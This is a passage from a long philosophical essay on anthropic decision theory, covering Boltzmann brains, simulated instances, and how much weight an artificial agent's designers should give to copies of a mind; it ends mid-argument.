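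The sum covers every Boltzmann brain b that would do a if and only if she did, whether or not it is a copy of her. P(b) is the probability that b exists, and k(b, a) is how happy b would be if it did a. Armstrong gives each brain full weight. We can use another rule by multiplying each term by an instance weight.

Suppose an agent can spend the next five seconds concentrating on her work, which is worth 1 to her goals, or thinking of something pleasant, which adds 0.1 to her happiness. The causal agent values concentrating at 1 − p and the pleasant thought at 0.1, so she concentrates unless p is above 0.9. If the other agent expects n linked brains, she values concentrating at 1 and the pleasant thought at 0.1 + 0.1n, so she concentrates unless n is above 9. These thresholds match, because an agent who has nine Boltzmann copies and thinks she is equally likely to be any of the ten has a p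 of 0.9. If each brain has a weight of w, the other agent concentrates unless nw is above 9.

Armstrong thinks the argument has few practical implications for people with limited time and attention. It gives you a reason to choose a happy thought for the brains' sake only while you are thinking about them and taking correlated choices into account. It gives you no reason to become more altruistic, more cheerful in general, or more committed to updateless decision theory. Nor does it give you a reason to train yourself to cheer up more easily, because some Boltzmann brains find this easy and others find it hard, and your training only changes which of them resemble you.

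A reader objected that a description-length rule gives simpler minds more weight, and that you are probably one of the simpler ones. The reader argued that your choice would then be linked to the largest group of brains, so you should always think happy thoughts. This conclusion depends on adopting such a rule and on the rule giving the brains enough total weight to matter.

### Brains that last for an hour

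The chance of a Boltzmann brain forming in the vacuum falls so fast with its duration that a two-second brain is as unlikely as two separate one-second brains. Armstrong tentatively infers that any longer life in the vacuum is only a series of unrelated moments that happen to fit together, in which no decision causes what follows.

The chance of a thermal brain forming depends on its mass, not on how long it lasts. Half a gram of matter and half a gram of antimatter could power a human brain for about 140,000 years. Armstrong first concluded that most thermal brains' experience belongs to long-lived minds in small, efficient computers. Donald Hobson, a commenter, pointed out that an extra kilogram of equipment divides the chance by about e^(10⁶⁹), which no realistic gain in lifespan can offset. Armstrong accepted this correction, which implies that most of the experience belongs to short-lived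 brains.

Even so, there could be an enormous number of long-lived Boltzmann brains. If a person and her life support weighed a tonne, the chance of their forming would be about e^(−10⁷²), but Carroll's long-lasting universe would still contain about e^(10¹²²) such people.

In another online discussion, someone asked why a person who might soon dissolve should spend the next hour lifting weights instead of eating chocolate. One participant replied that she should choose the policy that is best for her ordinary versions, because she cares about them more. Another reply was that if she survives long enough to do either, she is probably not a Boltzmann brain. But a fluctuation could produce a person inside a machine that simulates an ordinary life for an hour. One participant argued that such fluctuations are so much more common than ones the size of a cosmic region that she would eat the chocolate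 rather than press a button to save 10⁴⁰ lives.

This argument applies to an agent with full weights even if she doesn't think she is in such a machine. Suppose that e^(10¹²²) duplicates in machines face what seems to be the same choice, and the chocolate is worth 1 to each. The button is worth 10⁴⁰ and works only in the ordinary world. The chocolate has far more total value, even if she gives each duplicate a billionth of the normal weight. For the button to be the better choice, she has to limit the total weight of all the duplicates.

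### Locating a brain in the heat death

Description length provides such a limit. Under UDASSA, a brain that takes many bits to locate has little weight. Matolcsi argues that particles would rearrange themselves so many times before forming your brain by chance that specifying the date alone would take roughly as many bits as your brain has atoms. If the wait is e^(10⁶⁹) years, specifying its length takes about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits, whereas Finney's pointer to an ordinary brain needed fewer than 1,000 bits.

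Boltzmann brains don't get more total weight by being more numerous. As a reader of *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* pointed out, picking out one of X brains takes about log₂ X bits. Each brain then gets 1/X of the weight of the program that generates them all, so together they have no more weight than that program.

But a program can also locate a Boltzmann brain without specifying its date. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Kaarel pointed out that the program can first locate you on Earth, then search the heat-death era for the first exact match. The extra instructions have a fixed length, however long the search takes. Matolcsi guesses that this gives your Boltzmann versions a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, relative to you. He thinks you can still ignore them because you can do little for them, but he finds even this weight unreasonable. He sees the same kind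 of trick in the scheme to create a world by printing its program across the galaxies.

Kaarel also worried about the choice of universal computer. If the search takes only about 20 bits to describe, some fairly simple computers have it built in and need extra instructions to avoid it. Using such a computer would give Boltzmann brains more weight, and no amount of observation would correct this.

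*Dust theory*, from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, raises the same problem without an endless future. If a sequence of brain states on a computer can be a life, perhaps the states don't need to cause one another. Somewhere in a cloud of dust, some set of particles always corresponds in its arrangement to your brain at this moment, and another set corresponds to your brain a moment later. Matolcsi gives these "lives" almost no weight because a program would have to pick out every particle separately. Armstrong dismisses them because nothing causes their beliefs to fit the world around them.

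### The evidence of an orderly world

Matolcsi's repaired version of UDASSA uses simple probability distributions over moments. Some are spread across so much time that they contain mostly Boltzmann brains, while others cover only the first 100 billion years and contain practically none. Both kinds have significant weight. He relies on the fact that almost all Boltzmann brains would experience something like television static. Yudkowsky, who wrote the explanation of Boltzmann brains mentioned above, adds that even if such a brain saw orderly shapes on its left, it would almost certainly see chaos on its right.

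Seeing an orderly world is therefore strong evidence against being a typical Boltzmann brain, but it is no evidence against being an exact duplicate of an ordinary person, the case that worries Carroll.

Suppose a small universe contains 10 ordinary observers, all of whom see what you see. A large universe contains the same 10 observers plus 10³⁰ Boltzmann brains, 10¹⁰ of which also see what you see. Under SSA, with every observer in the reference class, your experience favours the small universe by about 10²⁰ to 1, because almost nobody in the large one shares it. But if you learned that you were in the large universe, you would be almost certain that you were a Boltzmann brain, since all but 10 of the observers there who see what you see are Boltzmann brains. Under SIA, your experience favours the large universe by about a billion to one.

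Davenport and Olum suggest waiting a second to see whether you still exist. Most Boltzmann brains fail this test, but they can't notice that they failed because they no longer exist. Davenport and Olum therefore also give a version in which you check whether your observations continue to make sense.

### Can anyone believe a theory that predicts them?

Carroll proposes giving a prior probability of zero, or close to it, to theories in which the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. He calls these theories *cognitively unstable* because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed. A randomly formed brain's memories of astronomy are random too, so anyone who concluded from astronomy that she was probably a Boltzmann brain would have to stop trusting the astronomy. His argument does not assume we know that we are not Boltzmann brains.

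Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, objects that this rule should also apply to deluded people in simulations, whose number we might control. Suppose we install sensors that will create a vast number of deluded simulated people if a nuclear war starts. Since the rule practically excludes worlds dominated by such people, we should be confident either that something will always stop us from installing the sensors or that there will be no war. Both conclusions are absurd. An agent who followed the rule could also make terrible decisions. If she thought there was a 10% chance of a war that would be 1,000 units worse than peace, she would value the sensors at 100 units, although they would do nothing to prevent the war.

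In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you believe contains aspirin, then read the label, which seems to say that the pills are "Labelscramble", a drug that makes people hallucinate random labels. If you took the drug, you can't trust what you read, and if you didn't, you should believe the label. But you can ask how likely this experience was under each hypothesis without trusting your eyes.

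For example, suppose something could have gone wrong in 100 ways, such as a drug or a printing error, and you gave each a probability of 1 in 10,000 beforehand. Each would make you see this label one time in 1,000, compared with one time in a billion if everything is normal. You should now be about 99.99% sure that something is wrong but only about 1% sure that you took Labelscramble, and these beliefs are stable.

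Elga, in an earlier paper, found little comfort in this result. Evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains might similarly make you confident that something is badly wrong, without showing you what. To work that out, you would have to ask what you would believe if you set aside almost all your memories, and he doubts that this question has a usable answer.

Some philosophers deny that you must treat yourself as equally likely to be any of your duplicates. Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain* (2025) that evidence for an enormous number of Boltzmann duplicates does not confirm that you are one of them. The usual reply is that if two observers in the same world have the same evidence, you have no reason to think you are more likely to be one than the other.

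Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* suggests a less alarming explanation. ΛCDM could be reliable over billions of years but fail over the immense times that Boltzmann brains require. Physicists already view quantum field theory in a similar way, trusting it at the distances they can test but expecting a deeper theory to replace it at much smaller ones. ΛCDM could fail if, for example, empty space decays into a different state, though the physicist Don Page estimated that this would have to happen within 20 billion years to solve the problem. Dark energy might instead weaken until the universe collapses, or strengthen until it tears everything apart.

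This explanation avoids Elga's objection because it doesn't exclude any world in advance. But Maggiani has to assume that self-locating evidence follows either something like SSA or another rule that doesn't strongly favour worlds with more observers. Under SIA, even a medieval peasant looking at a cloud would have overwhelming evidence for Boltzmann brains, which is partly why he sets SIA aside. He also accepts that many theories with Boltzmann brains could together be likely even if each is unlikely, so ruling them out still takes a general assumption against scepticism.

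*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the Boltzmann brain problem comes from reasoning without a prior preference among possible patterns, not from particular cosmologies. Without such a preference, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contains none. Observers with a universal prior still reason as ordinary observers, even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. On this view, the number of Boltzmann brains a cosmology predicts is no reason to reject it.

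### What can an updateless agent use?

In *Forcing Anthropics*, Yudkowsky argues that Boltzmann brains are hard to dismiss without anthropic updating. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a billion copies of you wake in green rooms and one in a red room, or the other way round. You wake in a red room. You might still give each outcome of the toss 50%, because a copy of you would have woken in a red room either way. But a random process that generates every possible experience would also generate your orderly one, so by the same reasoning the order you see is no evidence against that process. Since the process is very simple, you would then have to believe in it and expect chaos in the next moment. Yudkowsky could not accept this, so he kept anthropic reasoning for the time being despite his doubts about it.

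A commenter replied that an updateless agent can't refute the claim that she is a Boltzmann brain, but doesn't need to. How much weight Boltzmann brains get is part of her values. She chooses a policy for when she sees an orderly world, based on what it achieves for everyone who carries it out. Another commenter said that Boltzmann brains gain nothing from acting rationally, so she should choose for the sake of those who aren't Boltzmann brains.

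The same approach keeps ordinary evidence useful. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin and the other at 3.1. Whichever is correct, 99 of 100 ordinary astronomers get the correct reading and one gets the other, while 10¹⁰ Boltzmann brains seem to remember each reading. An agent who remembers 2.7 is offered a bet that it is correct. If the brains count fully and value their winnings as much as the astronomers do, she compares 99 + 10¹⁰ winners if 2.7 is correct with 1 + 10¹⁰ losers if 3.1 is, and bets as if 2.7 were barely more than 50% likely to be correct. If the brains count for nothing, she bets as if it were 99% likely. Giving all the brains together a millionth of the astronomers' total weight barely changes that figure.

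She can often reach 99% even if she gives each brain full weight. A brain that vanishes within a tenth of a second can't spend its winnings, so v(i) is zero and m(i) doesn't matter. She needs to limit the brains' weight only when the benefit is immediate, as with a happy thought, or when the brains last long enough to receive it.

An updateless agent can treat Maggiani's alternatives to ΛCDM as possible worlds with ordinary prior probabilities, without deciding between SSA and SIA. She could also adopt Carroll's prior of zero, but if ΛCDM turned out to hold for ever, she would have given no weight to anyone in the actual world, including everyone on Earth as well as the Boltzmann brains.

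## How much should simulated instances count?

An updateless agent can ignore most Boltzmann brains because they vanish before her choices can benefit them. This reason doesn't apply to simulated people, who might live for years and benefit from what they decide.

There may also be a great many simulated instances. According to Bostrom's simulation argument, at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive to become technologically mature, almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Harris notes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at around 20%. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi points out that people living at a decisive moment in their species' history use only a tiny part of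 the universe's energy. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilisation uses a billionth of its resources to simulate such people, he expects the simulated ones to vastly outnumber the real ones.

An updateless agent can ask what her policy achieves in all of these instances together.

### Number, weight and stakes

Suppose an agent can spend a day on work that might improve the distant future, or visit a sick friend. At the base level, the work achieves S more than the visit. In a simulation that will end next week, the work achieves nothing, and the visit is better by s. There are N such simulations, and she gives everyone inside them a weight of c. Working is then the better policy if

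S > cNs,

so the verdict flips when c is S/(Ns). If S is 10¹² and s is 1, the results are:

| Number of simulations | Total value of the visits when c = 1 | Weight at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁹ | None: working is better even at full weight |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1/1,000 |
| 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 1 in a billion |

With 10¹⁵ simulations, an agent should visit her friend if she counts simulated people fully, but work if she gives them a weight of 1/10,000.

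Self-locating probabilities give the same result as full weights. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 10¹⁵ simulated instances or the one at the base level, her chance of being at the base level is about 10⁻¹⁵. The work is then worth 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹² = 0.001, and the visit is worth about 1. Being almost certainly simulated doesn't settle what she should do, because with only 10⁹ simulations she would still be almost certain that she was simulated, but the work would be worth about 1,000.

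She may also be unsure whether the simulations exist. If there is a 20% chance that 10¹⁵ exist and an 80% chance that none do, the expected number is 2 × 10¹⁴ and the verdict changes at a weight of 1/200. This 20% is the probability that the simulations exist, whereas Bostrom's is the probability that we are simulated. The two would be nearly equal under SSA if the reference class included only people in the agent's situation. Under SIA, she would be almost certain that she was simulated.

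### Does the base level dominate?

Matolcsi mostly acts as if he were not in a simulation. He argues that much of his impact comes from his base-level version, who lives at a crucial time in history and so can have a far larger effect than any one simulated version. He calls this a reverse Pascal's wager, in which the gods (here, the simulators) almost certainly exist, but the stakes are much higher if they don't, so you should act as if they didn't. He also thinks the best actions are essentially the same inside a simulation, partly because of why outsiders might run one. If he is right about that, c makes no difference.

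If the best actions do differ, the agent has to multiply the stakes in one simulation by the number of simulations before comparing them with the stakes at the base level. Brian Tomasik did this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), in response to the view that our effects on the next few billion years matter so much that helping anyone today is negligible. If most simulations end early, an attempt to influence the far future succeeds only at the base level, while help for people and animals alive now also reaches their counterparts on every simulated Earth.

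Tomasik compares the two kinds of action by the amount of experience they affect. Let E be the amount on Earth over the next century or two, and R the much larger amount that an average civilisation will eventually produce with its computers. If that civilisation devotes a fraction F of R to simulating whole planets at our stage of history, near-term help can affect E + FR for each real planet.

Action aimed at the far future can affect R, with two adjustments. T measures how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which might be more intense than ours and easier to control. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future at all. The value of far-future action divided by that of near-term action is therefore

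RTD/(E + FR) = TD/(E/R + F).

A larger R makes the far future more important, but it also allows more simulations to be run. The ratio can therefore never exceed TD/F, however large the future is.

Tomasik's estimates are admittedly rough. He sets D at 1/1,000. One reason is that he might be 75% confident that an action will reduce the suffering of wild animals soon, but only 53% confident that it will do good in the distant future. Later generations may also undo what we achieve. He sets T at 10,000, since a ten-thousandth of future experience might be 100 million times as intense as ours. For F, he supposes that a ten-thousandth of future experience goes to simulations of the past and that 1% of this covers our stage, which makes F one in a million. The ratio is then

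10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷,

so the far future still wins by a factor of 10 million. Without simulations, and with E/R at 10⁻³⁰, it would win by a factor of 10³¹. Tomasik regards 10⁷ as small enough, given the uncertainty, to leave the question open.

His argument does not require simulations to be likely. If there is a 1% chance that F is one in a million and a 99% chance that there are no simulations, the ratio rises only to 10⁹. A commenter in another discussion thought F should be much smaller. Tomasik doubts it is below about 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰, because at least a few civilisations would probably value accurate simulations of the past for their own sake. At 10⁻²⁰, the ratio would be 10²¹.

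An instance weight c multiplies F, so the ratio becomes TD/(E/R + cF). With Tomasik's values for T and D, near-term help can't be better at any weight up to 1, because TD is 10 and F can't exceed 1. If T is 1, D is one in a billion and F is still one in a million, near-term help is better by a factor of 1,000 at full weight, and it stops being better when c falls to 1/1,000.

How strongly we can influence the far future therefore matters at least as much as the weight of a simulated person. Tomasik himself says that the far future would clearly matter more without the discount D, because a civilisation can't spend more than all its computing on simulations. Matolcsi's guess of a billionth of a billionth corresponds to an expected F of 10⁻¹⁸. If R is 10³⁰ times E, there are then on average a trillion simulated Earths for each real one, but the far future still matters more unless TD is below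 10⁻¹⁸. One can therefore consistently believe, as Matolcsi does, that simulated instances vastly outnumber base-level ones and that base-level stakes are still decisive.

Long-lived simulations would strengthen the case for far-future action. Two simulations that each had a future a fifth as large as the real one would add 40% to what such action could affect. If the agent has no base-level instance, perhaps because the simulators added miracles to her world, S is zero and any positive weight is enough to favour the visit.

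Her policy may also change the number of simulations. Suppose a simulated Earth contains 10,000 years of wild-animal life for every year of human life, and simulating these lives uses all of the computing power. If people destroyed 90% of wildlife habitat, the same computers could run almost ten times as many simulations, so the total amount of wild-animal life across them would fall by only about 0.1%. Tomasik thinks such a large offset is unlikely, because simulators may not want more runs and may spend most of their computing power on oceans, soil and weather.

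### Simulations of a single person

Simulating one decision by one or a few people takes far fewer resources than simulating a planet, so Matolcsi thinks such simulations are plausibly more common. With the resources needed to simulate a world of 8 billion people, a civilisation could simulate one of those people 8 billion times. She would seem to be surrounded by other people, but those people would have no experiences and she could not help them.

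Suppose an agent can give up a pleasure worth 1 to provide a stranger with a benefit worth 100. Giving it up is worth 99 in a full simulation and −1 in a simulation of her alone. If instances of both kinds count equally, she should keep the pleasure only if she has more than 99 solo instances for every instance in a full simulation.

Solo simulations need less computing, but that alone doesn't produce that ratio. If civilisations used equal amounts of computing on the two kinds and divided the solo simulations evenly among everyone, she would have one solo instance for each full one, and the other solo instances would be of other people. Tomasik similarly expects solo simulations to make little difference, because civilisations that run enormous numbers of simulations of one particular person are probably rare. It may also be hard to fake a conversation with a friend without simulating the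 friend and the friend's friends.

The ratio would be higher for people or moments that interest simulators. Tomasik suggests that celebrities may have more simulated copies than farmers. Matolcsi thinks anyone making a decision that might matter for humanity's future, even one about whether to publish a blog post, should take seriously the possibility of being in a short solo simulation. A politician with 1,000 solo instances for every full one should keep the pleasure in the example above. But powerful people can often do more good while giving up less, and if the stranger's benefit were worth 100,000, she should still give up the pleasure.

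Simulations of a single party, or of human society without detailed animals, fall between these extremes. Tomasik guesses there might be 5 or 20 simulations without animals for each one that includes them. If there are 20, an attempt to help animals would succeed in one simulation out of 21. He also notes that simulations that use less computation are more likely to include the people around you than people you never see, which may justify giving slightly more weight to those nearby.

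### Which worlds should a decision be aimed at?

The effect of a policy also depends on how many civilisations there are and how much each will control. In 2022 Tristan Cook, who was modelling how common expanding alien civilisations might be, proposed a measure of this called *decision-worthiness*. It indicates how far an agent should act as if a possible world were the actual one. For a total utilitarian, it is

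probability of the world × number of her copies × resources that each copy's civilisation will control.

An average utilitarian divides this by the resources that all civilisations in the world will control, because the inhabitants of the others also affect the average. (This assumes that civilisations create people in proportion to their resources.)

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the lonely world, only one civilisation expands into space, and it contains a copy of the agent. In the crowded world, 50,000 civilisations expand, and 1,000 of them contain a copy.

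| | Lonely world | Crowded world |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | 1 | 1,000 |
| Resources each copy's civilisation will control | 100 | 2 |
| Resources all civilisations will control | 100 | 100,000 |
| Total utilitarian's multiplier | 100 | 2,000 |
| Average utilitarian's multiplier | 1 | 0.02 |

A total utilitarian should act as if the crowded world were 20 times as likely as the lonely one, and an average utilitarian as if the lonely world were 50 times as likely as the crowded one.

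Cook found a similar contrast in his full model. A total utilitarian should act as if there were only a 0.2% chance that ours will be the only expanding civilisation in a region the size of the observable universe. An average utilitarian should act as if that chance were between 70% and 94%, depending on the prior probabilities. Trade with aliens could make an average utilitarian give more weight to worlds with many civilisations, because her civilisation could then also influence some of the aliens' resources.

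Cook's measure leaves out most simulated copies. He distinguishes three groups: copies in civilisations that expand, copies in civilisations that never expand, and copies in smaller-scale simulations. He counts only the first group, which assumes that the base level dominates. He concedes that if the effects of our choices fade before our descendants expand, copies in the first two groups would be equally important.

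Including the simulations might not change how a total utilitarian compares worlds. If every expanding civilisation spends the same fraction of its resources on simulating its own past, one with twice the resources runs twice as many simulations. The simulated copies then add to each world's importance in the same proportion, whatever their weight. The weight could still affect whether the agent should help the distant future or people alive now.

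A later series of posts on space-faring civilisations gave a formal version of the measure. It defines a world's *decision-relevance* as the part of an expected-value calculation that depends on the world and not on the particular action. An agent can therefore estimate it before she knows what her options are, for example when deciding which scenarios to study. It is the product of three factors:

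probability of the world × change in value she can make directly × correlation multiplier.

The multiplier depends on how much of the world is controlled by agents whose choices are linked to hers, and on how strong those links are. Cook counted only exact copies, but this version can include people who reason in a similar way. If a link of strength 1/1,000 counts for a thousandth of an exact copy, a million such people add as much as 1,000 exact copies. The multiplier can also include simulated instances, and an agent who discounts them would have to apply the discount c there.

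### Is being simulated a reason to count for less?

Many reasons for giving simulated people less weight are about how long their lives last or what they can achieve, which the stakes already reflect. If a simulation lasts a week and a base-level life has 50 years left, a benefit that lasts for the rest of the person's life is worth about 1/2,600 as much in the simulation. An agent who also sets c at 1/2,600 to reflect the shorter life will divide the benefit by almost 7 million.

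An agent can also count a simulation's lack of detail twice. A simulation that models neurons only crudely might reproduce a person's behaviour but contain less experience. If everyone in it has, for example, a third of the usual amount of experience, Tomasik suggests counting an instance of the agent there as a third of a copy, because it can do only a third as much good. The mistake would be to multiply the benefits to those people by a third again.

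Someone who doubts that simulated people have experiences can weight them by her probability that they do, so a 10% probability gives them a weight of 1/10. But most minds in the far future may also be digital, so the same doubt may equally reduce the value of actions that affect the far future. Tomasik therefore thinks that people who don't care about simulations should usually care less about the far future too.

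Uncertainty about values is harder to turn into a weight. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one or a tenth as much. If she measures value in biological lives, a simulated life is worth 0.55 on average. If she measures value in simulated lives, a biological life is worth 5.5 on average, so a simulated life is worth about 0.18 of a biological one. Tomasik mentions this kind of difficulty, known as the two-envelopes problem, but does not solve it.

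A description-length rule gives simulated people less weight if they are harder to locate. In one of Tomasik's illustrations, a program can find the biological person on the planet where a civilisation began, but to find her simulated counterpart it must specify planet 5,381,320,108, compartment 82,201 and simulation 861. These numbers take about 58 extra bits, so the simulated person has less than 10⁻¹⁷ of the original's weight. If every address up to those numbers contains a simulation, the simulated people together have about as much weight as the original. Base-level stakes would then outweigh simulated ones whenever S is greater than s. But people in the far future may also have long addresses, which would reduce S as well.

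Counting exact copies only once also limits the total weight of simulations, but this rule applies to any identical minds, simulated or not. Tomasik expects most simulations to differ in small details anyway, even when the people in them make the same decisions.

Even after accounting for all this, the agent could give simulated people less weight simply because they are simulated. One might argue that a life based on false beliefs about the world is worse than one in touch with reality. That could justify valuing some achievements or friendships less, an adjustment that belongs in v(i), but it is hard to see why it should make a toothache matter less.

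Like a flat discount on copies, a pure discount for being simulated changes nothing if it applies equally to everyone the agent can affect. It matters when the interests of people at different levels conflict. Suppose she sets c at 10⁻¹⁰ to stop simulated people from outweighing the far future. If she were at the base level and had to choose between saving one person there and keeping a simulation of 8 billion people running, she would shut the simulation down, because the simulated lives would together count as 0.8 of a life.

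## Who sets the weights for an artificial agent?

A person who found that her discount on simulated lives had led her to shut down a world of 8 billion people would probably reconsider the discount. An artificial agent would reconsider only if something in its design led it to. There is an argument that its designers cannot avoid choosing its weights:

1. An updateless agent has no self-locating probabilities that could supply the weights.
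2. No observation shows which weights are right.
3. An agent that reflects on its weights judges any change by the weights it already has.
4. Its starting weights therefore come from whoever specifies or trains it, even if only by default.

The claim about self-locating probabilities is well supported. In Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, the price Beauty will pay for a coupon depends on how much she cares about her other waking. Even an agent that updates on its own existence needs a weight for a copy's winnings. Someone also has to define whether a copy of a selfish agent counts as the individual it cares about. Description length would supply weights, but someone has to choose to use it and pick the universal computer that defines it.

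### Can an agent learn its weights?

The 2018 post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (UDT is updateless decision theory) challenges the claim about observation with a game that someone can play many times without losing her memory. In each round, there is a 1 in 11 chance that a machine turns the player into 100 copies, and otherwise nothing happens. Everyone who exists at the end of a round plays the next one. Before each round, a player chooses between a bet that pays every copy a dollar if the copying happens and a bet that pays her a dollar if it doesn't. SIA multiplies the 1 to 10 odds of copying by the 100 copies, which gives odds of 10 to 1 that she will end up as one of the copies. SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 that she won't.

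Now suppose an updateless agent values each final copy at the average of the weights that SSA and SIA would give it, and never revises this mixture. At the start it is indifferent between the two bets. Later, one instance remembers five rounds with copying and three without. SIA makes that history 10² = 100 times as likely as SSA does, so nearly all the weight on this instance's descendants comes from the SIA half of the mixture. The instance bets as if its chance of being copied next were

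(100 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11)/101 ≈ 0.90.

An instance that remembers three rounds with copying and five without it bets the other way at the same odds. Each instance behaves as if experience had taught it which rule was true. The post's author hoped that past events affecting the Earth's population might give us similar evidence, which would undermine the view that there is no unique answer.

A reader asked whether someone could run this experiment to find out which rule is right. One reply was that she could once she had uploaded her brain, but that people who tried it would disagree. If 1,100 people play a single round, the machine copies about 100 of them, and afterwards 10,000 people remember copying while 1,000 don't. Most of the people who now exist have evidence for SIA, but 1,000 of the 1,100 original players have a successor with evidence for SSA. Whether the experiment favours SIA therefore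 depends on whether we count people or original players, and the experiment was supposed to settle that question.

Another commenter objected that suitable weights can imitate any kind of updating, including irrational kinds. In a series of coin tosses where tails creates copies, an agent might care a great deal about winnings its copies receive just after heads, tails, heads, but very little about winnings after the fourth toss, however it lands. It would then bet like someone who is confident now but certain to lose that confidence after the next toss.

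The post's author pointed out that one could add a third part to the mixture for people who care only about the physically continuous original, and agreed that the mixture is a "fixed measure of care". So experience can change which part of the mixture governs an instance's choices, but it can't show that the mixture was a good one. An agent that began with all its weight on SSA would keep betting against copying even if the machine copied it in every round.

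### Judging new weights by old ones

Suppose an agent that counts identical minds only once is running Dai's hundred machines, and someone offers to make it count every copy. After the change, it would use electricity worth, say, 50 units of value to keep the ninety-nine spare machines running. Those machines add nothing by its present rule, so it would judge the change to be a loss of 50 units. An agent that already counts every copy would refuse the opposite change, because it would then switch off ninety-nine machines that it now values at 1 unit each. Neither agent could point to an error in the other's reasoning.

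Some agents would change their weights, and one might do so in return for payment. The agent with erratic weights over coin tosses would want to stop its later self from neglecting the winnings it cares about now, but it would fix the inconsistency in favour of its current weights. The most important exception is an agent that treats its weights as a guess, as Matolcsi treats his in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. Its designers would then have to specify what it is guessing at. An agent that defers to its users' considered opinion may end up with different weights from one that defers to a philosopher's, so the designers would still be making the choice, but at an earlier stage.

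### Weights that nobody meant to choose

A programmer may decide how much copies count without ever thinking about copies. If she writes a loop that adds a score for every running process, each copy counts in full, but if she stores the experiences in a list that deletes duplicates, identical experiences count only once.

Training can leave the weight even less visible. If the number of instances never depends on what the agent does during training, agents with w = 0 and w = 1 behave alike, just as two Beauties with different values make the same bets about rain. Trainers who reward good behaviour then could not tell them apart. The agent's first decision about copies would depend on how its training happened to generalise.

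In November 2025, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of neglected problems that links to his 2009 post about the hundred machines. One commenter admired the list but had lost faith in making decision-makers understand such problems, and expected markets and governments to select only the parts of alignment research that serve their own ends. If the commenter is right, most artificial agents will have their weights set by organisations with little commercial reason to think about those weights.

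### Writing a rule down

Designers could write the weights into the agent explicitly. Others could then inspect the weights and test them on hard cases before anyone relied on them.

A short rule may be a poor match for what people want, however. Dai said in the comments on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* that he wrote the post partly to dispute Yudkowsky's claim that each person's preferences are complex but the method of combining them should be simple. Adding everyone up is a simple method, but Dai's preference for keeping one machine is a counterexample to it. A rule that respected this preference would also need to cover near-copies, voting processors and half-insulated wires.

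Matolcsi expects any formally defined set of weights to be open to tricks like the obelisk race, so he would rather leave room for judgement. This is harder for a designer, who has to find a way to build that judgement into the agent.

### Extracting the weights from people

Vladimir Nesov, replying to Dai, thought it was a mistake to ask what our preferences about copies ought to be, and suspected that they are just "a lot of irreducible data". He compared theorising about their content to looking for the animals whose shapes best match the continents. He thought people should instead work out how to specify a process that obtains preferences from human beings, considered as physical systems.

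Dai thought it would be a serious problem to verify that a subtle bug in the theory or the code had not corrupted the preferences the process produced. Nesov answered that there might be no explicit result to check. The aim would be a system that acts on the right preferences when placed among the people who have them. Its makers would need to understand it thoroughly, perhaps by studying simple examples, because it would be too late to debug it on a mass of incomprehensible data. Dai asked whether the examples would be as simple as a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule or a microbe. Nesov did not know, and added that an atom might not be simpler than a person.

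Copies make Dai's worry worse, because a small error in w has no effect on ordinary decisions. Another of his readers imagined nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, eight of whom have to die. The reader would save Alice and one Bob. With a flat discount that outcome is worth 2, while two surviving Bobs are worth 1 + w, so the preference shows only that w is below 1. To measure w, we could ask what chance p of saving Alice and a Bob, with nobody surviving otherwise, would be as good as saving two Bobs for certain. The answer satisfies

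2p = 1 + w,

so 55% implies that w is 0.1 and 50.5% implies that it is 0.01. Few people could say which figure was theirs. Yet an agent choosing between a trillion copies of one happy mind and 50 billion different happy people would value the copies at about 100 billion in the first case and 10 billion in the second. It would create the copies if w is 0.1 and the different people if w is 0.01.

There may also be no precise value of w to extract. Another reader of Dai's post observed that our intuitions evolved in a world where nobody could copy a person, so it is unclear how far to trust them here. If an extraction process produces an exact value, that value might only reflect how the process fills gaps.

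### Leaving the weights for later

Matolcsi doesn't think he has to settle his weights now. If the world becomes safer, he hopes to work out an idealised version of his values in what he calls a Long Reflection. He might spend it doing philosophy, consulting trusted AI advisers, enhancing his own intelligence, or raising children and giving them a share of his resources. He also expects to trade with people who have strong intuitions on different subjects from his. They can pool their resources and, on each subject, follow whoever feels strongly. Until then he mostly tries to keep options open, which includes making sure that humanity stays in control and gets good AI advisers. When he has to make an irreversible trade-off, he uses his best guess.

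An artificial agent could follow a similar plan, which would work well for Dai's machines. The agent could save the program and its current state, pause the ninety-nine spare machines, and restart them if it later came to favour counting every copy in full. But if it ran a million copies of a suffering mind while still deciding how much they count, it could not undo any pain they had already felt.

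Matolcsi's plan also depends on his advisers. If their weights lead them to treat a trillion identical minds as a wonderful future, they may guide his reflection towards it without intending to deceive him. So even people who leave the question for later need to take some care over the weights AI systems have in the meantime.

### Several rules with ceilings

Designers who can't decide between rules could give each one some weight in the agent's decisions. Matolcsi does this with the distributions he cares about. He first pictured them as members of a parliament who bet and bargain over influence, but he couldn't find a case where this worked better than a weighted sum. He also caps how much each distribution can contribute, and such a cap is useful for rules about copies too.

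Suppose an agent has enough resources to support 10³⁰ copies of one happy mind or, because different minds each need more resources, 10²⁹ different happy people. The agent divides its concern equally between a rule that counts every copy and a rule that counts identical copies only once. In the second calculation below, each rule's score is a fraction of the highest score possible under that rule with those resources.

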